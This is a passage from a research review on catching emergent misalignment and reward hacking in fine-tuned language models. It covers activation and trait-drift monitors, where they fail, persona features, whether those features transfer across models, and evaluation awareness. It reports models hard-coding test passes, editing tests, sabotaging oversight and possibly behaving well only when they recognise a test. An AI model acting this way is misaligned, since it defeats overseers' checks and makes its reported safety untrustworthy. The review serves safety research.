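| Seven trait drifts | Gradient boosting | 2.3% | 11.6% | 0.983 |
| Seven trait drifts | Linear | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Main axis of drift only | Random forest | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| One "evil" direction | Linear | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
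| Total distance moved | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The "evil" direction is the difference between a model's mean activations during evil responses and during helpful ones. A monitor using this direction missed few dangerous checkpoints but flagged a quarter of the safe ones. Switching the monitor to a random forest cut the false alarm rate to 8.4%, but it then missed 14.7% of the dangerous checkpoints.

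Seven directions of any kind would carry more information than one, but the choice of traits also matters. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced the traits with seven random directions, the forest missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints. With seven directions for unrelated concepts such as humour and formality, it missed 36.9%. Features from a small sparse autoencoder also did poorly, missing at least 31.8%.

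The results also depend on the regressor. With a linear one, the seven traits rank checkpoints no better than the "evil" direction does. With gradient boosting, another method built from decision trees, false alarms rise from the forest's 5 to 29. The calibration data gave little reason to prefer the forest. When Nghiem and colleagues held out each calibration dataset in turn, all three regressors scored between 70.5% and 71.7% on balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of dangerous and safe checkpoints classified correctly). A developer could reasonably have picked gradient boosting and got almost six times as many false alarms.

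Oddly, the forest did much better in the final test than in calibration. One reason is probably that the test was easier. All the dangerous test checkpoints came from the two bad-advice datasets, and the calibration data already included bad medical advice. When Nghiem and colleagues left the medical data out and tested on it, the forest missed 85% of the dangerous checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma.

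A forest predicts by averaging misalignment rates from its calibration data, so if no calibration checkpoint exceeds 6%, it can never predict more than 6%, however far the model drifts. In a further experiment that fits this explanation, the forests missed 68.0% of dangerous advice checkpoints when calibrated without advice data, but only 7.6% when data on reckless sports was added. Without the sports data, Qwen and Gemma had no dangerous calibration checkpoints and Llama had three, and the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint in all three models. Mistral still had 65, and the monitor missed only 1.9% of its dangerous checkpoints. Calibration therefore seems to need many dangerous checkpoints from the same model, though they need not be on the same subject.

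### Harmful change or just change?

All fine-tuning changes a model's activations, so the amount of training or an unfamiliar subject might set off an alarm even if the change is harmless. To test this, Nghiem and colleagues took a dataset of first-person stories endorsing reckless sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each prompt. They fine-tuned every model on 1,000 reckless answers and, separately, on the 1,000 matching safe answers, with the same settings and three random seeds.

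Training on reckless answers produced misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, depending on the model. Training on safe answers produced rates of at most 0.5%, but still moved the activations a long way. In Llama, safe training caused 72% as much drift as reckless training, while the predicted misalignment rate was only 21% as high. In Qwen, the figures were 65% and 39%. Across 312 checkpoints, the unchanged monitors missed 6 of the 96 dangerous ones and falsely flagged 2 of the 216 safe ones.

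The prompts, number of steps and settings were identical, so they cannot explain the difference. The two sets of answers may also differ in style, because GPT-4o wrote the safe ones for the experiment. The monitors are not very likely to be relying on style, though, because their calibration data included neither set. Most of the misses were in Qwen, where the monitor missed 4 of 8 dangerous checkpoints. Qwen's misalignment rate only just passed the threshold.

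### Timing

In 24 of the 36 test runs, the model's misalignment rate passed 6%. The alarm came before that point in 4 of these runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and one checkpoint late in 4. On average, the alarm came 0.4 steps early, far less than the ten steps between checkpoints. The longest average lead was ten steps, for Llama trained on financial advice. All five false alarms occurred in runs that later became dangerous, so they could also count as early warnings. There were no false alarms in the 12 runs that stayed safe.

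The point at which a model becomes dangerous is uncertain. A checkpoint crosses the threshold when at least five of its 72 answers are misaligned. If the true rate is 6%, chance alone gives the number of misaligned answers a standard deviation of about two. Some of the leads and lags are therefore probably due to noise in the behavioural score.

This makes the monitor more useful as an easy-to-run screen than as an early warning. A developer could run it at every checkpoint, run the behavioural test only after an alarm, and return to an earlier checkpoint if the test confirms the problem. Calibration took 12 runs per model, so the monitor would start to reduce behavioural testing only after about a dozen further runs.

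### Where the calibration fails

Nghiem and colleagues also applied the forest outside the conditions for which they had calibrated it:

| Change | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompts for extracting the directions | 8.8% | 2.0% | 0.984 |
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 21.7% | 0.0% | 0.931 |
| Phi-4 14B, not in calibration | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.992 |
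| Qwen 2.5 14B, not in calibration | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.832 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, after recalibration | 16.4% | 0.0% | 0.930 |

The monitor's threshold transferred less well to full fine-tuning than its ranking did. Dangerous checkpoints still tended to score higher than safe ones, but the monitor missed 21.5% of the dangerous ones with gradient boosting. The drift built up over about 60 steps under LoRA but levelled off within ten under full fine-tuning. Lowering the threshold to 3.5% would have reduced the misses to 8.9%. However, Nghiem and colleagues derived the 3.5% threshold from behavioural scores from the same full fine-tuning runs, which a developer would not have in advance.

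The two larger models show that transfer can be unpredictable. The forest's results on Phi-4 suggested that it carries over to new models, but on Qwen 2.5 14B it missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints. The linear regressor, the worst of the three in the main test, did best on Qwen, missing 34.5%.

Longer training causes false alarms, because drift also accumulates on harmless data. In runs of 626 steps, an alarm based on the main axis alone flagged about 69% of checkpoints from harmless training. Nghiem and colleagues corrected this by adding a long harmless run to the calibration data and basing the alarm on the step number as well as the drift. The revised alarm missed no dangerous checkpoints in the long runs and flagged at most 2.8% of harmless ones. However, its accuracy is sensitive to the threshold, which is set at an estimated 0.5 probability of danger. A threshold of 0.6 would miss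 26.4% of dangerous checkpoints in Llama, and a threshold of 0.4 would flag 25.0% of harmless ones in Qwen.

Models that start out misaligned are harder to monitor. The original monitor never raised an alarm on such models at any threshold tried, and a recalibrated one flagged every checkpoint at thresholds up to 15%. This may be because drift is calculated by subtracting the starting activations, so zero drift shows that the model is like its starting point, not that it is safe.

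Nghiem and colleagues did not test the monitor under reinforcement learning. Elcock and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed both behaviour and internal measures less than fine-tuning did, so a threshold calibrated on fine-tuning may be wrong for reinforcement learning.

### Signs that come before reward hacking

The typical failure in reinforcement learning is *reward hacking*, earning a high reward in a way the designer did not intend, such as hard-coding the answers to tests. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for signs of it before it became common. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on competition programming problems and rewarded it for passing tests with known loopholes. One loophole let a program pass every comparison by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. A complete set of tests, not used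 for the reward, showed whether the program really worked. They counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the flawed tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones.

At each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues showed the model the same fixed solutions and asked whether each solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and what loophole it used, if any. Two other language models scored the replies from 0 to 5. Beigi and colleagues also recorded the activations at the end of each question, before the model replied, and projected them onto a concept direction for each of the three abilities. The abilities appeared in this order:

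| Ability | Step at which activations showed it | Step at which replies showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting what the tests accept | 43 | 47 |
| Identifying a loophole | 96 | 103 |

Sustained hacking, defined as a hack rate of at least 25% at two evaluations in a row, began around step 164. About 40 steps earlier, a combined score passed 0.35. This score is the share of known hacks for which the replies showed all three abilities. The 0.35 threshold is descriptive because it was chosen after seeing the run, but the score also passes nearby thresholds before sustained hacking begins.

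In some cases, the combined score also predicted later hacking better than the current hack rate did. Checkpoints with a high score but a hack rate below 5% had an average hack rate of 37% twenty steps later, compared with 25% for checkpoints that had a low score but already hacked 15–30% of the time.

Most of this warning comes from asking the model questions, which is a behavioural measure. The activations revealed the change only four to seven steps before the replies did. A developer could not have used them live in this run, because Beigi and colleagues computed the concept directions at step 200, after hacking had taken hold, and then applied them to earlier checkpoints. A live monitor would need directions from a previous run, which might not work in the new one. The directions appear to have some causal role, because removing all three from the activations lowered the hack rate by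 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy without a grader fell only from 0.61 to 0.59.

An alarm based on the combined score would also have stayed on after the behaviour improved. When Beigi and colleagues began rewarding a hacking model on the complete tests, the hack rate fell from 40% to 6% in 20 steps and later to 3%, but the score stayed near 0.73. The high score was still a valid warning, because the model could still exploit the flawed tests. When the researchers brought those tests back, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

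The score may be informative beyond coding. Across checkpoints, it had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the misalignment rate on the emergent misalignment questions, and it rose about 45 steps before that rate did. Both rise during training, so the correlation alone is weak evidence. The score's earlier rise is more persuasive, but it does not show that one causes the other.

### Detecting reward hacking as the model writes

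Another kind of monitor evaluates individual answers instead of checkpoints. It suits reinforcement learning because the model generates answers throughout training, which already produces the activations the monitor needs.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built one for three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model two LoRA adapters, one trained on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking. They passed activations from the last four layers through sparse autoencoders and fitted a linear classifier for each layer to tell the two adapters apart. For token $t$ and layer $\ell$, the classifier gives a probability $p_{t,\ell}$, and the monitor averages these over the tokens $\mathcal{T}$ and layers $\mathcal{L}$:

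$$P(\text{hack}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal{L}}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}} p_{t,\ell}$$

It flags an answer when the average is at least 0.5.

Wilhelm and colleagues tested the monitor on new adapters trained on mixtures with 5% to 90% hacking examples, using GPT-4o's verdict on each answer as the standard. The monitor's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of hacks found and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 on the mixtures. When the models reasoned before answering, the signal started high and faded in Llama but grew towards the end in Qwen, so a monitor that stopped reading early would do worse on Qwen.

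These scores are hard to interpret because the training labels record which adapter wrote an answer, not whether the answer was a hack. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise the adapter. A high F1 does not rule this out, because a monitor that flagged every answer from an adapter would have an F1 of 0.90 if GPT-4o judged 82% of those answers to be hacks.

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by labelling what the model did in each case. They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems, each with up to three rounds of writing code and running tests. In some, the model could edit the tests. The prompts invited shortcuts because only 0.9% of attempts contained one when the prompt was neutral and the tests were read-only. When the tests were editable, 19.5% of attempts still took a shortcut without the words "by any means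 necessary" in the prompt. GPT-5.4 judged most of the final files, and simple rules labelled those that clearly contained no shortcut.

The most useful finding from Jiang and colleagues is that detectors work far better when the training labels count every shortcut as harmful, not only the successful ones. A model that deletes a failing test is still cheating even if it then fails another test. In the training data with editable tests, 11,003 cases contained a shortcut, but only 294 of these succeeded, meaning they passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. A detector trained only on successful exploits therefore learns to treat 97% of the shortcuts as harmless. The evaluation compared shortcuts with honest attempts at the same problem, so that a detector could not score well by recognising problems that invite cheating. Detectors trained on successful exploits had AUROCs of 0.13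 to 0.65, often worse than guessing, while those trained on all shortcuts reached 0.96 to 0.998.

Their main activation monitor gives each token $i$ a score from layers 18 and 24, and averages the eight highest:

$$u_i = \mathbf{w}^\top\,\mathrm{LN}\big([\mathbf{h}_{18,i};\mathbf{h}_{24,i}]\big)+b,\qquad S=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i\in \text{top }8} u_i$$

Here LN rescales the joined activations to a standard size. Averaging only the highest scores helps when a shortcut occupies a small part of an answer. Suppose 20 of 600 tokens score 0.9 and the rest score 0.05. The average over all tokens is 0.08, which looks harmless, but the average of the top eight is 0.9.

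On new problems this monitor reached an AUROC of 0.987 and added about 3 milliseconds per answer. For finished code, however, the activations are hardly necessary, because a simple classifier using 22 features of the final files, such as deleted test cases, scored 0.985 without access to the model. The two make different mistakes. The file features were better when the model could edit the tests, and the activations were better when it could not. A combination that included both reached 0.997 and found 99% of shortcuts with 1% false alarms.

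The activation monitor has a clearer advantage before the code is complete. Three quarters of the way through the final answer, its AUROC was 0.949, compared with 0.902 for a probe that interrupts the model to ask whether it responded truthfully and then reads its activations. Jiang and colleagues measured this by cutting finished answers short, so the result doesn't show that the monitor would detect a shortcut before the model takes it.

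The monitor still worked reasonably well without the prompts that invited cheating. Of 4,000 attempts under the neutral read-only prompt, 37 were shortcuts. At the threshold that had given 1% false alarms in the main test, the monitor caught 73% of the shortcuts and flagged about 0.1% of the honest attempts, or roughly 27 correct alarms and 4 false ones. It transferred badly to a different coding environment, where its AUROC fell to 0.634. Pooling the same activations another way gave an AUROC of 0.917 there, but had done slightly worse in the main test.

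### Hallucination as an early sign

Developers without access to activations might look for a behavioural sign that appears before serious harm. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) tested in *Emergent Misalignment* whether hallucination, the tendency to make up facts, is such a sign. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on medical and mathematical data, each in normal, mildly misaligned and strongly misaligned versions. Every two training steps, GPT-4.1-mini scored the model's answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination and for "evil", meaning an active intent to harm or manipulate.

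In the medical runs with misaligned data, the hallucination score rose from the second step and peaked at about 95. The evil score rose later and peaked at about 40. Park and colleagues report a lead of 18 to 22 checkpoints, which would be 36 to 44 training steps. This is hard to reconcile with their other figures. They date the onset of evil behaviour to steps 14–16, so a warning at step 2 would come at most 14 steps, or seven checkpoints, ahead. By step 20, the evil score had reached 31 in the mild run and 47 in the strong one. Hallucination probably does rise first, but the useful warning period may be much shorter than reported.

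The sign also failed to generalise from medicine to mathematics. In mathematics, hallucination rose above 60 while the evil score stayed close to zero, so using hallucination to predict malice would have caused a false alarm. The misaligned data may explain this, because they teach false statements directly. If so, a rise in hallucination shows that the model is learning its examples, and whether broader harm follows depends on the subject.

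Unlike the trait monitor, a hallucination score needs no calibration runs and works through an ordinary text interface. But it requires generating answers and having a judge score them at every checkpoint, and a developer who already does this could test for harmful behaviour directly.

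## Do separately trained models share the same internal features?

A developer who has calibrated an internal measure on one training run can reuse it on the next only if it measures the same thing in both. If a direction tracks harmful intent in one fine-tuned model but writing style in another, a high reading in the second model is not evidence of harmful intent. Whether a measure transfers depends largely on how the models are related. Fine-tunes of one parent model start from identical weights, while models pretrained separately start from different random weights and usually learn from different text.

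### Model diffing

*Model diffing* is the search for interpretable differences between a model and a fine-tuned version of it. In its simplest form, a researcher passes the same text through both models, converts the activations to features with one sparse autoencoder, and ranks the features by how much their average activity changed:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

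Here $\bar{a}_i$ is the average activity of feature $i$ over all tokens and prompts. If one feature goes from 0.1 to 0.6 and another from 3.0 to 3.2, the first ranks higher because it rises by 0.5 and the second by only 0.2. Both models need the same dictionary, because feature 10 in one dictionary is unrelated to feature 10 in another.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) applied this to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a far larger model than those in most of this research. They fine-tuned copies of it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, or of wrong advice in one of eight subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Some of the advice was obviously wrong and some subtly wrong. They trained other copies on correct answers. A judge model scored answers to 44 questions, counting as misaligned only those that were malicious or promoted illegal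 or unethical acts. Fine-tuning on any of the incorrect datasets produced broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on the correct ones did not.

Their dictionary had 2.1 million features for the middle layer of GPT-4o, learned from pretraining text. The search went as follows:

1. Run the 44 questions through the original model and nine misaligned ones (trained on insecure code or obviously wrong advice), and rank the features by average increase.
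2. Take the top 1,000 and *steer* the original GPT-4o with each, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations of every token.
3. Keep the 40 features that produced the most misalignment, and find the highest strength for each at which no more than 10% of answers are incoherent.
4. Keep the ten that control misalignment most strongly, and read the texts that activate them.

The strongest of the ten features was tenth in the original ranking. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature because in web text it is most active on quotes from morally dubious characters, including war criminals and fictional villains. In chats it is most active on jailbreaks, especially those that ask the model to play a character without rules. Its peak activity distinguishes these prompts from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96. Six of the other nine features relate at least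 loosely to sarcasm.

Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, subtracting the direction almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. Steering strongly enough to cause misalignment also made some answers incoherent or cut them short, so steering is a cruder change than fine-tuning.

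In a further experiment, adding the feature's direction to the original model lowered the training loss on all the wrong-advice datasets and raised it on almost all the correct ones. Activating the feature is therefore one way for the model to fit wrong advice. Since the feature also affects answers on other subjects, this would explain why the effects of training on wrong advice about one subject spread to others.

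### One feature as a test for many fine-tunes

The increase in the toxic persona feature's activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main experiments. Wang and colleagues had ranked the features using only insecure code and obviously wrong advice, so the models trained on subtly wrong advice are a partial test on new cases. But all the models were fine-tuned from GPT-4o, and the advice datasets came from one generation process. The result is good evidence that one feature can distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones across many fine-tuning runs of the same original model on similar data, but it is little evidence about other original models.

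The toxic persona feature was also more active in models that passed the behavioural test. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was already clearly more active at 5%, where the misalignment score was still zero. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of reward hacking, such as skipping or rewriting tests. The misalignment score stayed at 0%, but the feature became more active, though less so than in the broadly misaligned models. In other behavioural tests, this model more often sabotaged oversight and gave confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have.

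The mixing experiment compared finished models trained on different mixtures of data. It shows that the feature responds to a smaller proportion of bad data than the behavioural score does, but not whether the feature would also rise earlier within a single training run. To use the feature as an early warning, a developer would also need a threshold low enough to catch the 5% mixture without flagging harmless runs. Perfect separation of fully misaligned models from aligned ones does not establish such a threshold.

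A monitor built on the toxic persona feature alone would also miss some misalignment. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on human-written code and answers sometimes produced moderate to high misalignment scores and a lot of incoherent text, but the feature was barely active in these models. Wang and colleagues think this is a different failure, in which garbled answers are occasionally harmful. When they discarded the less coherent checkpoints, misalignment fell below 1%.

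When a failure is unknown, a developer has no questions known to provoke it. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking using the fine-tuning examples instead. Out of 2.1 million features, the toxic persona feature ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm features ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. Someone reading through the top 100 would have found all four, but would still have had to recognise which of the 100 mattered.

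### The same search in open models

Outsiders cannot repeat the GPT-4o experiments because the model's weights are not public. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search on four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared each misaligned model with a version of the same model fine-tuned on good advice in the same subject, rather than with the original model. A feature that becomes more active only because the training data are about medicine does so in both versions, so the comparison cancels it out.

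Misalignment rates after fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or security advice ranged from 16.7% to 35.0%. Vetter and colleagues took the 200 features that had risen most and the 200 that had fallen most, and picked candidates by reading short descriptions of them. They then steered the good-advice models with these candidates:

| Model | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Strongest feature | Misalignment rate when steered |
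|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% |

Only a fifth of the candidates worked, but that is far better than chance. Features picked at random from the same top 200 averaged at most 0.2% misalignment in the three smaller models, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected features. How much a feature had risen did not predict how strongly it controlled behaviour. The ranking therefore narrows the list of candidates, but steering is still needed to identify which ones control behaviour.

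Fine-tuning Llama on bad medical advice suppressed a feature for the model describing itself as an assistant. Strengthening that feature through steering cut misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%.

The method and the general kind of feature replicate across these models. Gemma 3's jailbreak persona resembles GPT-4o's toxic persona, but this comparison is based on descriptions of the text that activates each one. The strongest features in the other three models look rather different. Each model has its own feature dictionary, so a reading from one can't be converted into a reading from another.

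### Do fine-tunes of one parent move in the same direction?

A concept direction can be computed without a feature dictionary. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues subtracted a fine-tuned model's mean activation on aligned answers from its mean on misaligned ones. According to Wang and colleagues, adding this direction made the aligned model misaligned, and removing it from many differently trained misaligned models made them more aligned. Li, Dai and colleagues report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that the directions from different fine-tunes had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, but they dispute how far the finding generalises.

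*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports similar agreement among three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports. On a scale where 1 means the activations shifted in exactly the same direction, the three scored 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters of matching form.

Nadaf also looked for the shared structure in the parent model before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the parent the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing a careful speaker. Only the instruction changed, so the difference in activations reflects how the speaker was described. For each of four subjects, Nadaf summarised these differences by the four directions that captured most of them. The resulting sets overlapped by 0.51 on average,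 where identical sets would score 1 and random ones 0.0008.

Adding this structure to the parent's activations produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, while a random vector of the same size produced none. Removing it from an already misaligned model during generation eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. The rest may depend on other directions, or the removal may have been too crude. Still, this is the most convenient case for reuse, because a developer could extract the directions from the parent once and apply them to every later fine-tune. The evidence comes from a single parent model.

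Li and colleagues show where the agreement breaks down. They extracted directions from fine-tunes of two 32-billion-parameter models and compared them within each parent:

| Parent | Training data compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical and financial advice | +0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and odd aesthetic tastes | +0.80 |
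| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | +0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The format of the examples seems to matter as much as their subject. Rewriting the medical advice as code, with the same content, reduced the similarity to 0.46. Removing a direction found in a different model can also increase misalignment. The Olmo model trained on medical advice had a misalignment rate of 4.5%. Removing its own direction reduced the rate to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%.

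Insecure code is a weak trigger in many open models, so its direction may be based on a small difference and be very noisy. Noise could explain a cosine near zero but is a less plausible explanation for a threefold rise in misalignment, though that rise comes from one pair of fine-tunes.

These results are compatible with the finding that a single feature rose in all the misaligned versions of GPT-4o. Suppose one kind of training shifts three features by (1, 3, 0) and another shifts them by (1, 0, 3). The first feature rises by 1 in both cases, yet the cosine similarity of the two shifts is only 0.1. A difference of means combines everything that changed, while a sparse autoencoder may isolate the shared part. Wang and colleagues found that the insecure-code model had the most distinctive pattern across the ten misalignment features, which fits this explanation.

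Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. They measured how far 822 prompts lay from the harmful training data in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to prompts closer to that data, with an average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. When they instructed the original models to be evil, the correlation ranged from −0.66 to +0.69.

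The figure of −0.73 probably overstates how predictable a single answer is, because Li and colleagues grouped prompts into bins of up to 20 and reported the result from the best layer. The general pattern still matters for monitoring, because if misalignment is stronger on prompts close to the training data, a persona feature's reading may depend on which prompts the developer uses. A fixed set of general questions could then give a weak signal after training on an unusual format.

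### The same direction, the same components, the same effect

Two fine-tunes that share a direction may produce it with different parts of the network, or with the same parts used in different ways. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested these possibilities on three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B, trained on the same three subjects as Nadaf's.

To test for a *shared location*, they looked for the attention heads that push activations towards misalignment. For each fine-tune, they computed a misalignment direction from 50 pairs of good and bad answers. They then copied the output of one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's layer-23 activation in that direction. Of the 368 candidate heads, three were in the top five for all three fine-tunes.

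If every head were equally likely to make the top five, the chance of even one appearing in all three lists would be below one in a thousand. Heads just before layer 23 may have an advantage, which would make the overlap less surprising. But the heads also affect behaviour. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model, and compared the result with replacing random heads from the same layers:

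| Training data | Misaligned answers, unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Reckless sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

To test for a *shared function*, they transplanted the outputs of the three common heads from one fine-tune into another and measured how much the receiving model preferred a fixed bad answer over a fixed good one. The finance model's preference was 0.013. Replacing its head outputs with the original model's lowered this to −0.107. Using the medical model's outputs instead gave −0.037, which restored a little under 60% of the lost preference. Across all six pairings, the average restoration ranged from 59% to 119%.

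The heads are therefore partly interchangeable, but they may not perform the same computation, because a head's output also carries changes that fine-tuning made in earlier layers. Haseeb and Tahir measured only how the transplants changed the preference between fixed answers, not how they affected free text. Both this test and the replacement test used just nine prompts. All three datasets consist of advice, where directions already agree. A fine-tune on insecure code would be a harder test, given the mismatch Li and colleagues found.

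A shared location would help developers by narrowing down where to measure, but only models fine-tuned from the same base model would share one. A given head in layer 21 is comparable across these three models because it was the same head before fine-tuning.

### Tracing persona features to web text

If models fine-tuned from the same parent strengthen the same features, the parent probably learned those features in pretraining. Vetter and colleagues looked for the kind of text these features came from. The four models' pretraining data are not public, so the researchers used a million web documents from an open collection instead. They averaged the activity of 23 misalignment-causing features over each document and read the documents that scored highest.

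Many of these documents were about villains, domination or coercive control, often from fan pages about fictional characters. Others had no common subject but shared a mocking tone. This is evidence about what the features respond to, but to show that such documents taught the models these features, someone would have to pretrain a model without such documents.

In a test that needed fewer resources, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 documents that most activated one of its features. That feature's activation rose in 21 of 23 cases, but human-written documents did not make the models coherently misaligned. Even after the researchers cleaned the documents and paired them with suitable questions, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. A persona feature can rise without broad misalignment, so a monitor that tracked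 only that feature might raise a false alarm.

The outcome changed when GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents. After training on 1,000 of these pairs, Gemma 3 27B had a misalignment rate of 10.4%, and 9.6% of its answers were incoherent. Training on pairs based on random documents gave a misalignment rate of 4.0%. Both the content and the form of the examples therefore seem to matter, although the experiment cannot separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from the effect of the machine-written style.

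Documents selected with one model's feature also worked on another model. Pairs based on Gemma 3's documents raised misalignment in Gemma 2 9B to 10.8%, higher than the 7.1% from pairs based on Gemma 2's own. The effect was weaker in the other direction, at 5.8%. Text can transfer between models even when their features have no common coordinates. These findings suggest ways to intervene, such as filtering the data or blocking the features during fine-tuning, which *BLOCK-EM* (2026) attempts.

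### Models pretrained separately

Two models can arrange concepts in the same way but use different coordinates. Suppose one model's mean activation is (1, 0) for harmful text and (−1, 0) for harmless text, so projecting onto the direction (1, 0) tells them apart. In another model, the same arrangement could be rotated by 90 degrees, with means of (0, 1) and (0, −1). All distances are the same, but both means project to zero on (1, 0), so that direction can't be used to tell harmful text from harmless text in the second model.

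de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, measured how far the coordinates of real models agree. An axis here is a single entry of the activation vector. They ran 627 sentences through the small model Pythia-160M and through other models from six families, with up to 3 billion parameters. They matched each axis in one model to the most strongly correlated axis in the other, then measured the correlation on sentences they had not used for matching. As a comparison, they rotated one model's activations at random, which keeps all distances but scrambles the axes.

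The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after rotation. The difference is small, but the correlation was higher with the original axes in all 12 pairs, so the axes are not completely arbitrary. For a second Pythia-160M that differed only in its random seed, the correlation was 0.30. Even then, an axis accounts for only about 9% of the variance in its best match, so copying a concept direction entry by entry from one of these models to the other would fail.

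Agreement between the two models rose a great deal when de Varda and colleagues fitted a rotation to align them, so much of the models' structure may match after such a mapping. However, the study covered only single axes and ordinary language, so it does not show how well a mapping would preserve a misalignment direction.

A sparse autoencoder can be designed to map several models to the same features. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary for four separately pretrained models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder, which converts its activations into the common features, and its own decoder, which converts them back. During training, the features computed from one model must also reconstruct the other models' activations on the same text. This gives feature 10, for example, a similar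 meaning in all four models.

The common dictionary was slightly less accurate than dictionaries trained separately for each model, explaining 80.3% of the variance in the activations on average, compared with 83.1%. Its features were 1.8 times as strongly correlated between models as features from separate dictionaries that Ognev and colleagues matched afterwards. Some of this agreement results directly from the training objective. Descriptions written for the common features also remained accurate for the individual models, which is more convincing evidence of shared features because the objective did not require it.

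Ognev and colleagues also attached a new model by training only its encoder and decoder, leaving the dictionary and its descriptions unchanged. A developer moving to a new parent model could in principle use this method to keep a list of named features instead of identifying them all again. The experiments tested reconstruction and the meaning of features, but not whether a feature such as the toxic persona would keep its link to misaligned behaviour.

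Without a mapping of this kind, a developer can reuse the contrasting examples, test prompts and search procedure on a new parent model, but has to recompute the directions. The developer also needs to check the alarm threshold, since Nghiem and colleagues' trait monitor worked on one new model and failed on another.

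## Can internal measures show what behavioural tests miss?

A good score on a behavioural test is ambiguous if the model can tell it is being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports the UK AI Security Institute's tests of whether Claude models would continue work that compromised AI safety research. Opus 5 did so in 2 of 1,482 samples (0.1%), compared with 13.6% for the earlier Claude Mythos 5. The Institute warned that every model could distinguish the test scenarios from real use when asked. Opus 5 may therefore be safer, or it may have behaved better because it recognised the test.

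Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it treats as real and never in those it treats as tests. If it recognises 80% of test scenarios as tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 2%. If further training leads it to recognise 95%, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, although the model is no safer in real use. Something like this may already happen. According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a training method called deliberative alignment greatly reduced scheming in reasoning models, but evaluation awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

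*Evaluation awareness* means recognising a situation as a test. A model may verbalise it, for example by writing that a scenario looks artificial, and a developer could discard those answers. Internal measures might detect the remaining cases, where recognition affects the model's behaviour but the model never mentions it.

### Features that grew during post-training

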